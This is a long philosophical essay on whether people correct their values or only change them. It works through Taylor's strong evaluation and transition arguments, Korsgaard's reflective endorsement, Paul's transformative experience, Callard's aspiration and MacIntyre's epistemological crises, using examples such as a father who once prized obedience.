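Watson himself proposed distinguishing desires by their source. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Upbringing can produce desires of the same kind. A man raised to think that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it when he sees no justification for staying married, and Watson denied that he values his marriage. On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as his idea of a good and defensible life.

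The father may still bristle when a grandchild answers back, years after he stopped thinking that children should keep quiet. On Frankfurt's account, he has a desire he would rather not have. On Watson's account, that desire has less standing than the belief that leads him to reject it, because the desire is left over from his training and does not express a judgement about what is good.

But at thirty the father was calm and sincere, and he would have called obedience part of a good life. Watson's test establishes that this value was his own, but it can't establish that the value was right, and Watson didn't design it to. Watson also agreed in effect with Neurath, since he held that a person can disown some of his ends and principles only from the standpoint of others he still holds.

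### Higher and lower desires

For Frankfurt, approving of a desire means preferring to have it. Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, thought that this left out most of what people do when they evaluate themselves. A hungry man may put off lunch so that he can both swim and eat. He has nothing against eating now, and has to choose only because of the timetable. Taylor called this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, people judge their desires to be noble or base, profound or superficial, courageous or cowardly. Someone may refuse to run away because it would be cowardly, even though running would not keep him from anything else he wants. That conflict does not depend on circumstances, since courage consists partly in resisting the urge to run.

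The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre held that people create such standards by choosing them. His example was a young man who has to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thought that nothing could settle the matter for him, so he simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the example supports the opposite conclusion, because if the young man had created both claims on him by choosing them, he could end his agony at any time by cancelling one. In Taylor's view, he faces a dilemma only because he takes himself to be bound by claims he did not create.

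Making a strong evaluation thus involves more than having a second-order desire, because the person takes the desire to be worthy or unworthy independently of what they happen to prefer. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) shows that Taylor took this idea further over the years, and by 2011 was writing that people who make strong evaluations assume there is a truth of the matter, which they can get wrong. He had also come to regret the word "evaluation", because it suggests that people create values by evaluating.

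The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that someone convinced of the superiority of her fashions or her social class would count as a strong evaluator. Meijer answers that strong evaluation concerns goods that people see as incomparably higher, which they ought to desire even if they don't. But a committed snob sees good breeding in the same way. A duellist of 1800 who thought it base to refuse a challenge also had a rich vocabulary of worth, which he used to justify shooting people. He claimed that his judgement was true, but nearly everyone now thinks it was false.

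Paul Johnston, another critic, argued that a person can regard all his evaluations as expressions of his dispositions and still make choices. Taylor answers such people by asking what they would mind losing. A man may not care if he stops liking a certain ice cream, but he would probably be horrified at the thought of no longer caring about people being tortured. Meijer complains that Johnston never addresses this argument. The argument does show that people do not hold all their preferences in the same way. But the willing addict would also fight to keep his craving, so dreading the loss of a value does not show that the value is sound.

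### Values that survive their own inspection

The American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard made self-approval an explicit test in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A person finds out what her moral feelings are and where they came from, and then asks whether she still accepts their claims on her. Korsgaard called this reflective endorsement and found it in Hume. At the end of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that people's moral sense leads them to approve of that same sense when they examine its origins. He traced it to sympathy with other people, which people with a moral sense admire.

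Not every faculty passes this test. Earlier in the same book, Hume had found that the understanding destroys itself when it follows only its most general principles. A careful reasoner checks how reliable her judgement is, then how reliable that check was, and so on, losing confidence at each step until she has none left. Values can fail in a similar way. Suppose the father discovers that he came to prize obedience because he worked night shifts and needed a quiet house. If he also thinks that parents should not run a family for their own convenience, he can no longer endorse the value once he knows its source.

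If a value fails his scrutiny, he therefore learns something by standards he already accepts, although he could respond by becoming more tolerant of convenience. He learns less if the value passes. For example, a vain man who examines his vanity and learns that it came from his mother's admiration may well find that explanation charming and see no reason to change.

Korsgaard thought Hume had stopped too soon. She imagined a lawyer who discovers that a client made a second, valid will, which leaves a fortune to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. Hume said that people approve of justice because the general practice is useful. If the lawyer knows this, she can see that justice will do no good in this case, and she may ask why she should not burn the will. Korsgaard concluded that people have to test each motive before acting on it, by asking whether they could will it as a law.

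Korsgaard then tried to show that the test has moral content. People act for reasons that come from some conception of themselves, for instance as a mother or a citizen. They need such conceptions because they are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. So anyone who values anything must value their own humanity and, Korsgaard argued, everyone else's. If this is right, Caligula violates standards he is already committed to, and reflective endorsement is more than self-approval.

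G. A. Cohen, replying in the same book, described an idealised member of the Mafia who lives by a code of strength and honour, endorses it on reflection, and would despise himself for breaking it. Korsgaard accepted that the code puts him under a real obligation, but said that he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would find if he reflected far enough. Her reply depends entirely on the argument about humanity, and the last step of that argument is doubtful, because a man may value his own capacity for reasons without thinking that a rival's capacity gives *him* any reason. If that step fails, the Mafioso can reflect fully and still endorse his code.

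### Putting a value into words

Taylor argued that examining a value often changes it, whereas all these tests assume that it stays the same. People may have only a confused sense of what matters to them, and describing it makes it more definite. He called such descriptions articulations.

Taylor gave the example of a man who overeats and is ashamed of it. The man sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. A friend persuades him that the real issue is cholesterol and an early heart attack, and that his shame is left over from childhood fears. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but no longer for the sake of self-respect, so the motive itself has changed. This does not settle whether the friend's description was truer than his own. Taylor insisted that some articulations of our motives are more truthful than others, and that even a false one can change the motive it describes.

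Taylor concluded that every formulation of a value remains open to challenge. Someone who questions his most basic values has no fixed yardstick left and relies on what Taylor calls his "deepest unstructured sense of what is important". Taylor compared this to working on a philosophical problem, where people start with a question they know is badly put and hope to improve it along the way. But the sense that is supposed to check the new description may already have changed to fit it. For example, once the overeater has learned to think about cholesterol, the language of dignity may sound overwrought to him.

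Other people's descriptions can have the same effect. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about "looping effects", in which experts classify people, the people change because of the classification, and the experts then have to revise it. His main case was multiple personality. When psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities, and Hacking reported that within a decade the average was 17. We can't tell from the rise alone how deeply patients changed. Some may have learned what their doctors expected to hear, and the doctors may have got better at finding what they were looking for. The same doubt arises about values. A woman who reads that she is a "people-pleaser" may become less generous, or she may stay just as generous but start apologising for it.

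Hacking also argued that new descriptions can make the past indeterminate. People act intentionally under descriptions available to them. If nobody in the father's circle had the idea of a "controlling parent" when his children were small, there may be no definite answer to whether he meant to be one, even though everyone agrees about what he did.

### Discovery, replacement or articulation

When the father told his daughter that he had really wanted respect, he might have discovered what he had valued all along. He might instead have replaced one value with another, or made a partly formed value definite.

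If it was a discovery, his conduct at the time should bear it out, particularly when a child showed only one of respect and obedience. If he was angrier with a child who did as she was told while rolling her eyes than with one who refused politely, he has evidence for respect that predates the description and so can't have been produced by it. If he punished both alike, or if neither ever happened, his past conduct fits either word. His treating argument as insolence doesn't help decide between them, since a man might do that to protect his authority or his dignity.

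Ammann (2023) makes the general case against discovery in *Premise one*, arguing that people do not carry their future values in a latent form. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or she may come to think that the state must have a monopoly on force because that keeps violence down. If her experiences could have led her either way, neither value was already there. Supposing that a hidden value settled the outcome in advance would not help anyone predict it. People also meet situations they had never conceived of, and they can hardly have had a latent view about each one.

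This is convincing against the idea that a *complete* set of adult values lies hidden in the child, but it does not rule out discovery altogether. An explorer who could have sailed to either of two islands still discovers the one he reaches. The child had nothing to discover only if the two outcomes conflict and neither is more faithful to her original hatred of violence. That may be true of only some children.

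A sharp conversion is naturally read as replacing one value with another. Ammann gives the example of Anna, who eats meat until she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals. We don't have to assume that her earlier values already supported vegetarianism. But if she only replaced one value with another, calling the change a correction requires a separate argument that the new value is better.

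Articulation is harder to picture, because it implies that a description can be better or worse without copying a fixed original. Mozart's Requiem, which he left unfinished, is a useful comparison. His pupil Franz Xaver Süssmayr completed it, and later musicians have made their own versions. They can't check a version against Mozart's finished score, because there isn't one, but they can still say that a passage is clumsy or that it ignores a sketch. Several completions may be equally good, and judging them takes musical taste.

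In the same way, the father's word "respect" is a better articulation if it makes sense of more of what he felt and did, including the things he would rather forget. What he felt before he found the word is the best evidence, because the word could not have influenced it. But he knows much of it only from memory, and in studies of "choice blindness" people have given reasons for choices they never made.

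The reading suits many ordinary cases, but its evidence is limited because an articulation can accurately describe a bad value. If the father had always wanted to be feared, the accurate word would help him understand himself, but he would still have to decide whether to keep wanting that.

### The case that values only change

Perhaps nobody ever corrects a value. A careful defender of this view would concede that people correct their factual beliefs, find better means to their ends, and sincerely feel that they have learned what matters. But the defender would claim that we can explain this feeling without supposing that any values were mistaken.

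Nobody can disown all of his values at once, so a person judges the values he gave up by the ones he now holds. Naturally, he finds the old ones wrong. The father reports a correction, and so does his neighbour, who moved in the opposite direction. A report is evidence of correction only if people would be less likely to make it when no correction had occurred. On the defender's account they would be just as likely to make it, so hindsight is not evidence of correction. Feedback strengthens the point, because once a person adopts a new description, his reactions begin to agree with it and seem to confirm it.

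The way most people acquire their values makes the change-only view even more plausible. In the Minds Almost Meeting podcast episode *Can We Change Values?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people pick up their values quickly and sloppily, from sources such as parents and films, which he thinks is a reason to be willing to revise them. But a defender of the change-only view can reply that the replacements come from the same kinds of source. Hanson's co-host, the philosopher Agnes Callard, adds that someone who worries that her values might be wrong must already value their being right, and she is not questioning that value while she worries.

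The argument gives strong reason to distrust hindsight, but weaker reason to doubt that people correct their values. If people would report a correction equally often whether or not one had occurred, their reports are not evidence for or against it. Not every case rests on hindsight, either. At thirty the father already wanted his children to be able to manage without him, and he would have admitted then that a daughter who asks permission to change jobs is not managing. A defender of the argument can call his change a better fit among values he already held. But this concedes that people correct some values by the standard of others, and leaves only the correction of a whole outlook in dispute. Taylor later tried to identify moves between outlooks that reduce error, which would extend the concession to some changes of outlook.

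The view also has an awkward consequence for brainwashing. At the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith has been tortured until he loves Big Brother. A defender of the view may hate what has happened to Winston, but can't say that Winston's values have become worse in any sense that he now has reason to accept. This position is consistent, and some people will accept it, but it implies that a person who fears brainwashing fears only that he will come to differ from his present self.

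### The self before and the self after

Winston's earlier and later selves disagree about the change, and the same may be true of anyone who has a child or joins a religious order. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She called an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. In her imagined example, your friends have all become vampires. They tell you that it is marvellous, and that you can't understand what it is like until you become one. Her main real example was having a first child.

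People can ordinarily choose by imagining each outcome and asking which they would value more. According to Paul, a woman deciding whether to have a child can't do this, because she can't imagine what it will be like for her. It's also unclear whose values she should use. If she uses her present ones, she may turn down a life that she would have loved. If she uses those of the mother she would become, the same reasoning would favor any experience that makes people approve of it afterwards, such as becoming a vampire. Paul suggested that she could instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become. This gives her a way to decide, but it doesn't tell her whether her new values would be an improvement, since she could also find out who she would become by joining a cult.

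Some critics replied that a woman deciding whether to have a child could consult parents or look at studies of how satisfied they are. Paul worried that someone who settles so personal a matter by other people's averages is no longer making the choice as her own. As a basis for judging values, this evidence has a more basic flaw, because it comes from people whom the experience has already changed. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued that a woman can reasonably decide against having a child without knowing what motherhood is like. She may care about her present commitments and not want to become someone who cares less about them, however happy that person would be. Her refusal is rational by her present standards, but the authority of those standards is in question.

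Elizabeth Harman had already given a reason for distrusting the later self in a 2009 paper on the thought "I'll be glad I did it". In her example, parents who can hear decide not to cure their baby's deafness. Years later they are glad, because they love their son as he is and can't wish he had been a different person. Their gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they decided rightly, because it comes from an attachment to the life their decision produced. They would have been just as glad if they had chosen the cure.

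Callard rejects the picture of two selves with a gap between them. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people usually acquire major values gradually, often over years. Her example is a student who takes a music class in order to come to love music. The music still bores her, and she may have to bribe herself to stay awake through a symphony. She could say she is taking the class for credit, but she would regard that as a poor answer. In Callard's words, quoted by Ammann, she has "an inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard calls reasons of this kind "proleptic" because the student acts on them before she can fully appreciate them. The student already judges that her own valuing falls short of a standard she has only begun to understand.

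In the conversation with Hanson, Callard connects this with doubt. To value something is partly to believe that it is valuable, but also to want it and to be open to feelings such as grief at its loss. When people doubt a belief, they test whether it is true and discard it if it fails. She thinks the wanting and the feelings can't be tested in that way. People improve their values by coming to value something more fully, and other things may then matter less to them. This fits the father quite well. He may never have refuted his belief in obedience. As his children grew up, he came to care more about their independence and gradually less about obedience.

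Ammann considers the objection that an aspirant has only found a new way to get something she already wanted. Garry, for example, learns to love poetry, but he may simply have discovered an efficient source of pleasure. If pleasure was all he wanted, he should be willing to swap poetry for a more pleasant pill and think that his efforts had succeeded. If he would instead feel that he had missed the point, he wanted more than pleasure.

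Aspiration to something bad is a more serious problem for Callard. A recruit to a violent sect may also feel shallow beside his teachers, go through the rituals at first without much feeling, and trust that he will understand their value later. His progress feels to him much as the music student's does to her. Callard's defenders can reply that the student is approaching a real good and the recruit is not. That is probably right, but it depends on the worth of music, which aspiration has not established. Failure is just as hard to interpret. If the student gives up on twelve-tone music after three years, she may have missed what is good in it, or it may contain less than her teachers thought. She can now judge this much better than when she began, but she learned how from the same teachers whose opinion is in question.

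## Arguments that one view improves on another

A music student may be able to show that she judges twelve-tone music better than she did three years ago, even if she can't prove that the music is good. She compares two stages of her own judgement, without having to say what the best judgement would be. In his 1989 working paper *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor argued that many of the best arguments about values make only this kind of comparison. He thought that people despair of settling moral disagreements because they expect a different kind of argument.

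### Starting from what the other person accepts

They expect a proof, which starts from facts or principles that everyone has to accept. Taylor called such arguments "apodeictic". He called the alternative "ad hominem", meaning an argument that starts from what a particular opponent already accepts, not an attack on the opponent's character.

Taylor used the Nazis as his test case. He pointed out that they never directly attacked the ban on killing innocent people, which would have left their critics with nothing to argue from. Instead, they claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. Critics can show that these excuses are false without first proving that murder is wrong. Taylor admitted that a convinced Nazi would probably not listen, but he denied that this made the argument any worse.

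Taylor wanted arguments to start from strong evaluations rather than from just any commitment. If a man relies on a value whenever he judges what is worth wanting, he can't reject it and still make sense of his own life. A man who can't give up smoking is committed to cigarettes in a way, but nobody could use this to show that he ought to smoke.

Reformers have often distrusted arguments that start from an opponent's own views. John Stuart Mill complained that moralists who rely on intuition make it impossible to revise people's present principles, and these arguments may seem to have the same fault. Taylor answered that people accept more than they have put into words. An argument can reveal a commitment that someone had not noticed, and much of what they do may turn out to be wrong by that standard.

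### Asking for criteria

Whenever Taylor discussed moral disputes with a class, a student would soon ask for "criteria". He took this to mean a consideration that both sides must accept, however firmly they hold their views, and that is enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, nothing meets both conditions. Some opponents of abortion find it decisive that a foetus is alive and human, but defenders deny that this makes it a person. Both sides agree that murder is wrong, but this doesn't resolve their disagreement. Anyone who thinks that reason needs criteria will therefore conclude that such disputes can't be settled by reason.

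Taylor replied that the same demand for criteria would make the history of science look irrational. Thomas Kuhn had argued that successive scientific outlooks differ even over what counts as a test of their truth, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend concluded that "anything goes". Yet hardly anyone doubts that Galileo improved on the physics he inherited. Taylor inferred that people can compare two views rationally without criteria. This removes one reason to despair about values, though it does not show that any moral argument has succeeded as Galileo's did.

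### Explaining how one went wrong

Taylor took the central idea from Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher. MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977, begins with ordinary people who find that they have misunderstood their own situation. A man who thought his colleagues valued him suddenly loses his job. Someone else falls out of love and can't see how she could have been so wrong about the other person. They discover that evidence which seemed to support one interpretation fitted rival interpretations equally well.

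Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that a new belief is not enough to end such a crisis, because the man also has to recover some trust in his own judgement. He needs a story that shows why his old belief made sense to him and how it misled him so badly. MacIntyre later set three conditions for resolving a crisis. The new view must solve the problem that caused the crisis, there must be an explanation of why the old view was open to that failure, and the solution and the explanation must fit into the longer history of the person or tradition. For example, if the man decides that his colleagues had always hated him, that would explain the sacking but not why they had invited him to dinner for ten years.

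MacIntyre thought that the most anyone can claim for a new story is that it is the best account so far, and that people's ideas of what makes an account good will change too. He complained that philosophers had usually been like Emma rather than Hamlet. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's place in society and adopts Mr Knightley's view, without considering that it might fail too. Hamlet finds that even the standards by which he judges events at the Danish court are open to question.

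### Galileo and the cannonball

People often compare two theories by counting how many facts each explains. Taylor, following MacIntyre, thought they could also ask how well each theory accounts for the other.

Renaissance followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it. A cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the muzzle, so they looked for something that kept pushing it, and never found it. Galileo and his successors dropped this assumption. That explained both the cannonball's flight and the Aristotelians' failure, since they had been looking for a cause that did not exist. The Aristotelians could not give a similar account of the new physics. A person can therefore gain understanding by moving from Aristotle's view to Galileo's, but not by moving back.

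In this case, the Aristotelians themselves had admitted that projectiles were a problem for their view before anyone solved it, so nobody can say that Galileo's admirers invented the problem later.

Taylor gave no moral example of this form, but the father who prized obedience could serve as one. Suppose that when his children were small, he noticed that the most obedient of them needed the most supervision. He first blamed her age and then her teachers. His present view explains what puzzled him, because he had taught her to wait for instructions. It also explains why he kept finding excuses, since a parent who thinks obedience is always good for a child won't suspect it as the cause. This argument works only if he was puzzled at the time. If he only now regards her behaviour as a problem, he has not shown that the change in his standards was an improvement.

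### A success that the other side can't explain

Some disputes are deeper because the two sides disagree about what an explanation should do. On Taylor's account, Aristotle's followers saw the universe as a meaningful order and wanted to find their proper place in it, while Galileo's successors wanted to understand it as a mechanic understands an engine. Taylor thought that if the two sides had debated before anyone had any results, neither could have defeated the other. An Aristotelian could object that none of the machines built later help anyone learn how to live, and Taylor observed that ecological critics still say much the same.

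But the Aristotelians had also assumed that material things embodied their forms only roughly, so that craftsmen might find a few useful tricks but no exact and universal laws. When the new physicists found such laws, the Aristotelians couldn't explain this success. They couldn't call it irrelevant either, because everyone treats the ability to find one's way about and get things done as a sign of some kind of understanding. Taylor thought this link between understanding and practical ability was a constant of human life, which the older science had recognised but given little importance.

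Taylor thought that a change in attitudes to cruel punishment had a similar structure. Michel Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* with a description of the torture and public execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century. Taylor found it hard to imagine modern parents taking their children to watch such an execution, at least openly and without shame. He thought that people in the eighteenth century already counted pain as a reason against doing something, but believed that other considerations outweighed it. In their view, a terrible crime upset an order that included both society and the universe, and the punishment had to inflict a great deal of pain to undo the evil. Once people stop believing in that order, they lose this reason for inflicting pain but still have their old reason against it.

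Taylor qualified this account himself. It depends on whether people had good reason to give up their old picture of the universe. He also accepted that other influences, some perhaps as sinister as Foucault believed, made them more reluctant to inflict pain. Another difficulty is that the people in Taylor's story mainly correct a belief about the universe, and even Hume would have recognised that kind of error. Their concern about pain becomes more important, but it was not mistaken before. A judge could also stop believing in a cosmic order and still think that murderers deserve to suffer, or that spectacular executions deter crime.

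The parallel with physics is also incomplete, because Taylor does not identify any success of the milder punishments that defenders of the old ones could not explain. One could look for such a success in crime rates after a country abolished torture. If crime did not rise, a judge who had predicted disorder would have to explain why, but a judge who cared only about giving criminals what they deserve would not.

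### Knowing that the step itself was a gain

In all these cases, the winner points to something that the loser has to recognise. Taylor thought that this was not always necessary. Usually someone first decides that a new view is better, then infers that adopting it was a gain. But if she already knows that adopting it removed an error, she can infer that the new view is better.

Taylor began by imagining that he walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully, and finds that it is definitely there. This is far less probable than his first impression, which was only that there might be an elephant. But he trusts the second look more because he knows how to improve his view of things and has just done so. People have checked what they see against what they touch and what others report, and so have learned that looking again helps.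 It is less clear how they could learn that a particular way of changing their values helps.

His next example is Joe, who can't tell whether he loves Anne. Joe resents her, and has confusedly assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that people can, the resentment no longer stops him from recognising how strong his love is. He can check the assumption without deciding how he feels about Anne, for instance by thinking of a brother whom he both loves and resents. But rejecting the assumption only removes a bad reason to doubt that he loves her. He still has to consult his feelings, and he could find that he feels little for her apart from resentment.

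Joe learns something about himself, whereas Pete changes his mind about how people should treat each other. Pete used to scream at his parents and behave arrogantly towards his younger siblings, and he was resentful and unhappy. His parents told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and Pete now agrees that he did. He had vaguely felt that the family owed him more because he was the eldest, though he would never have accepted that as a principle. Once he recognises the belief, he can't go on holding it, and he concludes that he was wrong to behave as he did. He is confident that he has grown morally because he reached this conclusion by clearing up a confusion.

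Pete's confidence may be justified, but the description he now accepts came from the people he was quarrelling with. If he had been doing most of the housework, he might have been right to feel cheated, and the social worker might have talked him out of a fair complaint by giving it an unattractive name. Pete could feel just as relieved in either case. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to know how the family divided the work, and whether Pete also rejects the principle when the eldest child of another family appeals to it.

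Taylor's examples concern changes in one person, as he noted, but he thought the same reasoning works between people. A friend can suggest to Joe that he is confusing two feelings, and Joe can see whether the suggestion fits. Taylor believed that this is the most common kind of practical reasoning. People point out a contradiction, clear up a confusion, or draw attention to something the other person has neglected, often because he had a motive for neglecting it. A contradiction is the easiest of these to demonstrate, but demonstrating one does not settle which side to give up, as Huck's case shows.

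### Better, without being right

A successful transition argument shows that Y is better than X, or "less false" in Taylor's phrase. It does not show that Y is true, or settle whether people who hold some third view should change their minds. A proof that gravity weakens with the square of the distance is stronger, because it rules out every other power. Pete may one day improve on his present opinion too, perhaps by concluding that families do owe their eldest children something, though not what he wanted.

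The claim is modest, which makes it easier to defend but also limits what a series of such arguments can achieve. Two strict parents might both stop valuing obedience for good reasons, and one might then come to value independence and the other family harmony. Each has improved on the view they shared, but neither argument shows which of them is now closer to the truth. A series of improvements may also stop short of the best view, just as a walker who only goes uphill may end up on top of a small hill rather than the highest one.

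The asymmetry between Aristotle and Galileo suggests a test for claims that one view improves on another. Someone who has described the move from X to Y as a gain should try, with equal care, to describe the move from Y back to X as a gain. If the second account is as plausible as the first, neither shows which view is better.

The test gives a sensible result for Winston Smith. His torturer tells him that he has been insane and that the Party is curing him, so Winston has an explanation of why loving Big Brother is a correction. But to accept it, he has to distrust his memory and his arithmetic. If he later came to trust them again and went back to hating Big Brother, he would recover evidence that the first change had destroyed, and he could explain why he had ever loved Big Brother.

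The neighbour went from an easy-going view to a stricter one, but his change is not necessarily the reverse of the father's. He may have cared too little about obedience and the father too much, in which case both men improved. To apply the test to the father, we have to imagine him returning to the opinion he held at thirty, knowing everything he knows now. He would have to argue that his daughter's phone call was unimportant, or that he had come to see caution as a defect because of the fashions of the day. The second argument is not absurd, so he still has to answer it.

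With religious belief, the test often produces a draw. Augustine's *Confessions* explains why his earlier ambitions left him restless, and Edmund Gosse's *Father and Son* explains how he grew out of the strict faith of his childhood, so each writer can account for the outlook he left. Readers will probably be more convinced by the book that ends closer to their own view. A person who can't think of a convincing story of returning to the old view may also just lack imagination, so it would be fairer to let an opponent write it.

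### Could a relativist accept all this?

Relativists about values think that values are right or wrong only relative to the outlook of a person or a culture. Levy (2000), in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, argues that Taylor has not escaped this view. Levy thinks Taylor's argument from the human condition may work for Taylor's own example but not in general. He thinks the transition argument is weaker still, because all its evidence is compatible with a thoroughgoing relativism. He adds that even if both arguments succeeded, someone who still rejected a practice that Taylor had vindicated need not be irrational.

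A relativist could accept that Pete has improved, because Pete himself rejects the belief he has uncovered. She would add that he has improved by his own standards, and that a boy who really believed in the privileges of the eldest would have no reason to follow him. More stories of the same kind won't refute her, since each shows improvement only by someone's own standards. Gracia Calandín reads Taylor differently, calling his position "hermeneutical realism" in *Charles Taylor* and using the transition arguments against relativism. But a realist needs people's shared standards to be more than a coincidence, and their finding a transition convincing does not establish that.

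Lowney finds a related tension in a later book by Taylor and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which they describe a progression towards increasingly adequate views and then defend a pluralistic conception of reality. Lowney argues that if they accept pluralism too soon, they let a form of relativism back in.

Levy's objection is weaker against the modest claim that people can correct their values, since a relativist who accepts that Pete cleared up a confusion is treating his change as more than a mere replacement. But transition arguments don't work against a Caligula who is not confused.

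Whether someone is irrational to refuse to change their view depends largely on why they refuse. Pete does seem irrational if he admits that his old belief was confused and keeps it anyway. But if he replaces it with a clear principle that eldest children deserve more, he has answered the argument.

### Who tells the story

Accounts of progress usually come from people who hold the later view, a difficulty MacIntyre recognized. According to the extracts in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative and the philosophy of science* (2018), he thought that people can recover a tradition only by retelling its history, and that each retelling will conflict with others.

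Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, describes a case in which such stories conflict. MacIntyre imagined someone in Ireland in 1700 who belonged to both the native Irish and the English settler communities. The Irish spoke of Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, which had kept its identity since 546. The settlers called the place Londonderry, which implied that they had a right to be there. They thought they had acquired land that belonged to nobody. The Irish agreed that it had belonged to nobody, but concluded that nobody could make it private property. The imagined person can't begin the story in neutral words, because she has to choose a name for the town.

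Deciding how to separate traditions raises a similar problem. In *Alasdair Agonistes*, Peña (2019) argues that intellectual history is continuous, and that anyone who divides it into traditions does so from within their own scheme, much as biologists divide living things into species. A historian who decides where one tradition ends and another begins also decides which failures count against which tradition. Peña adds that nearly all of MacIntyre's examples of people changing schemes come from natural science, where steady progress is a better description than it is in practical life.

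Taylor offered one consideration that does not depend on the winners' own account. He thought doctrines calling for greater respect for each human being have repeatedly attracted people. Conquest explains some of this, such as the spread of Islam in the Middle East and of liberalism in the colonies, but not the spread of Buddhism in India, Christianity around the Mediterranean or Islam in Indonesia. Popularity alone does not show that a doctrine is reasonable, as Taylor acknowledged, and astrology has also spread widely without conquest.

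Records made before the outcome was known are better protection against the winners inventing difficulties for the losing view. The Aristotelians' own writings, for example, show that they struggled to explain the motion of projectiles. If slaveholders or strict parents left similar evidence of difficulties they couldn't resolve, the winners did not make those difficulties up. An account of improvement deserves much less trust when the only evidence of such difficulties comes from people who had already changed sides.

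### Seeing the confusion in time

Even an honest narrator may see the faults of a view only after leaving it. Taylor accepted this, writing that the pattern of difficulties in an old view becomes clear only from the new one, and that in cases like Pete's, recognising the error and making the transition are the same event. But then a person seems to need the new view to learn that she should adopt it. A sect's teachers may tell a recruit that his doubts are only fear. Once he has joined, he remembers his doubts as fear and feels that he has overcome a confusion.

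The difficulty is more serious for some kinds of error than for others. Joe can find out that love and resentment are compatible while he is still unsure about Anne. At thirty, the father could have asked his children and learned that strict rules frightened them. Someone who holds the old view can check errors like these for herself. The recruit's supposed error is harder to check because it is a hidden motive, and his teachers can treat his denial as more evidence of it. A useful precaution is to ask, before the change, what would show that the proposed diagnosis is wrong. If the teachers can't name anything, the recruit has no reason to believe them yet.

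The philosopher Menachem Fisch is more pessimistic, arguing that people cannot rationally criticise their own framework of norms from within and so need criticism from others. Taylor would disagree. He held that real outlooks are not closed systems in which everything follows from stated principles, and that this is why rational transitions are possible at all. Other people may still notice a conflict between a person's values before that person does, though they can also misdescribe it, as Pete's social worker did.

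### Distant cultures

Taylor was most cautious about people whose ways of life are very different from his own. He admitted that we barely understand the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life. Cortés thought the Aztecs worshipped the devil, and Taylor suspected that only a sophisticated commitment to pluralism keeps modern people from judging them as hastily. He accepted that reason might be unable to settle some disputes between cultures, but he thought nobody could know this in advance, so people had to try arguing in each case.

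Taylor thought that all cultures treat human beings as especially important in some form. Some connect this importance with fixed roles for men and women, or even with the belief that humans are proper food for the gods. He argued that once people can imagine extending equal respect to everyone, they can't help finding it right unless a weightier consideration opposes it. Opponents of votes for women therefore had to explain why women were an exception, for example by claiming that they were less capable. Their critics could test such claims by letting women do the things in question.

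This argument can't persuade people who find equal respect unimaginable. Taylor's example was a Berber tribe in which, on one account, a man may have a duty to kill a kinswoman who has "lost" her honour. Quoting Mill to him would be pointless. But if he realises that other societies define honour differently, or that his own idea of it conflicts with what God demands, he may start to ask what true honour is. *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) similarly describes how a tradition in crisis may find a solution in another tradition, so converting need not be irrational.

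Taylor conceded that argument alone may not bring anyone to this point, and that trying might be hazardous. People who get there may be unhappier and may lose something valuable. He still called it a gain in knowledge, because every culture is one possibility among many. That seems right, but knowing it does not require anyone to accept equal rights. The tribesman could come to understand other ways of life well and still prefer his own code. Taylor allowed that some objections to universal rights might prove superior, and thought it more likely that reason would be unable to settle other objections.

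### Criticising a whole way of life

Social critics face the same problem as Joe's friend in Taylor's example, on a larger scale. If they judge a society by standards its members reject, the members can dismiss the criticism, but if they use only the standards its members already state, they may miss what is most wrong with it. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid both difficulties. She treats ways of life as attempts to solve problems, and criticises them for the crises they themselves produce. For her, a change counts as progress if people learn from the crisis, meaning that their new arrangements deal with the problem and help them understand why the old ones failed. MacIntyre set a similar requirement.

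Some of her readers prefer Taylor's version because it needs no general theory of historical learning. A critic can point to one contradiction or neglected fact and claim only that people would do better without that error. On a smaller scale, researchers have built a "moral graph" from people's judgements about which of two values it is wiser to live by.

Jaeggi's critics say that identifying a crisis already requires the standard that the crisis is supposed to supply. For example, a society might expect husbands and wives to love each other as equals but leave the wives without money of their own. If the law then makes it easier to leave and many wives do, a critic of these marriages can say that they failed to meet their own ideal. A defender can reply that they worked well enough until the law made it easy to give up on them, and that the crisis is the number of divorces.

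## Models of adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The critic and the defender of those marriages each rely on a principle about what marriage is for and on judgements about particular couples. Each could test the principle and the judgements against each other and change whichever seemed less secure. People who do this are looking for a reflective equilibrium. Many moral philosophers work this way, and a few have recently built computer models of the procedure, which can be used to check some old claims about where it leads.

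### Goodman's rules and Rawls's convictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), though his subject was logic. He argued that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the inferences they accept, and that they also check inferences against the rules they accept. They amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend.

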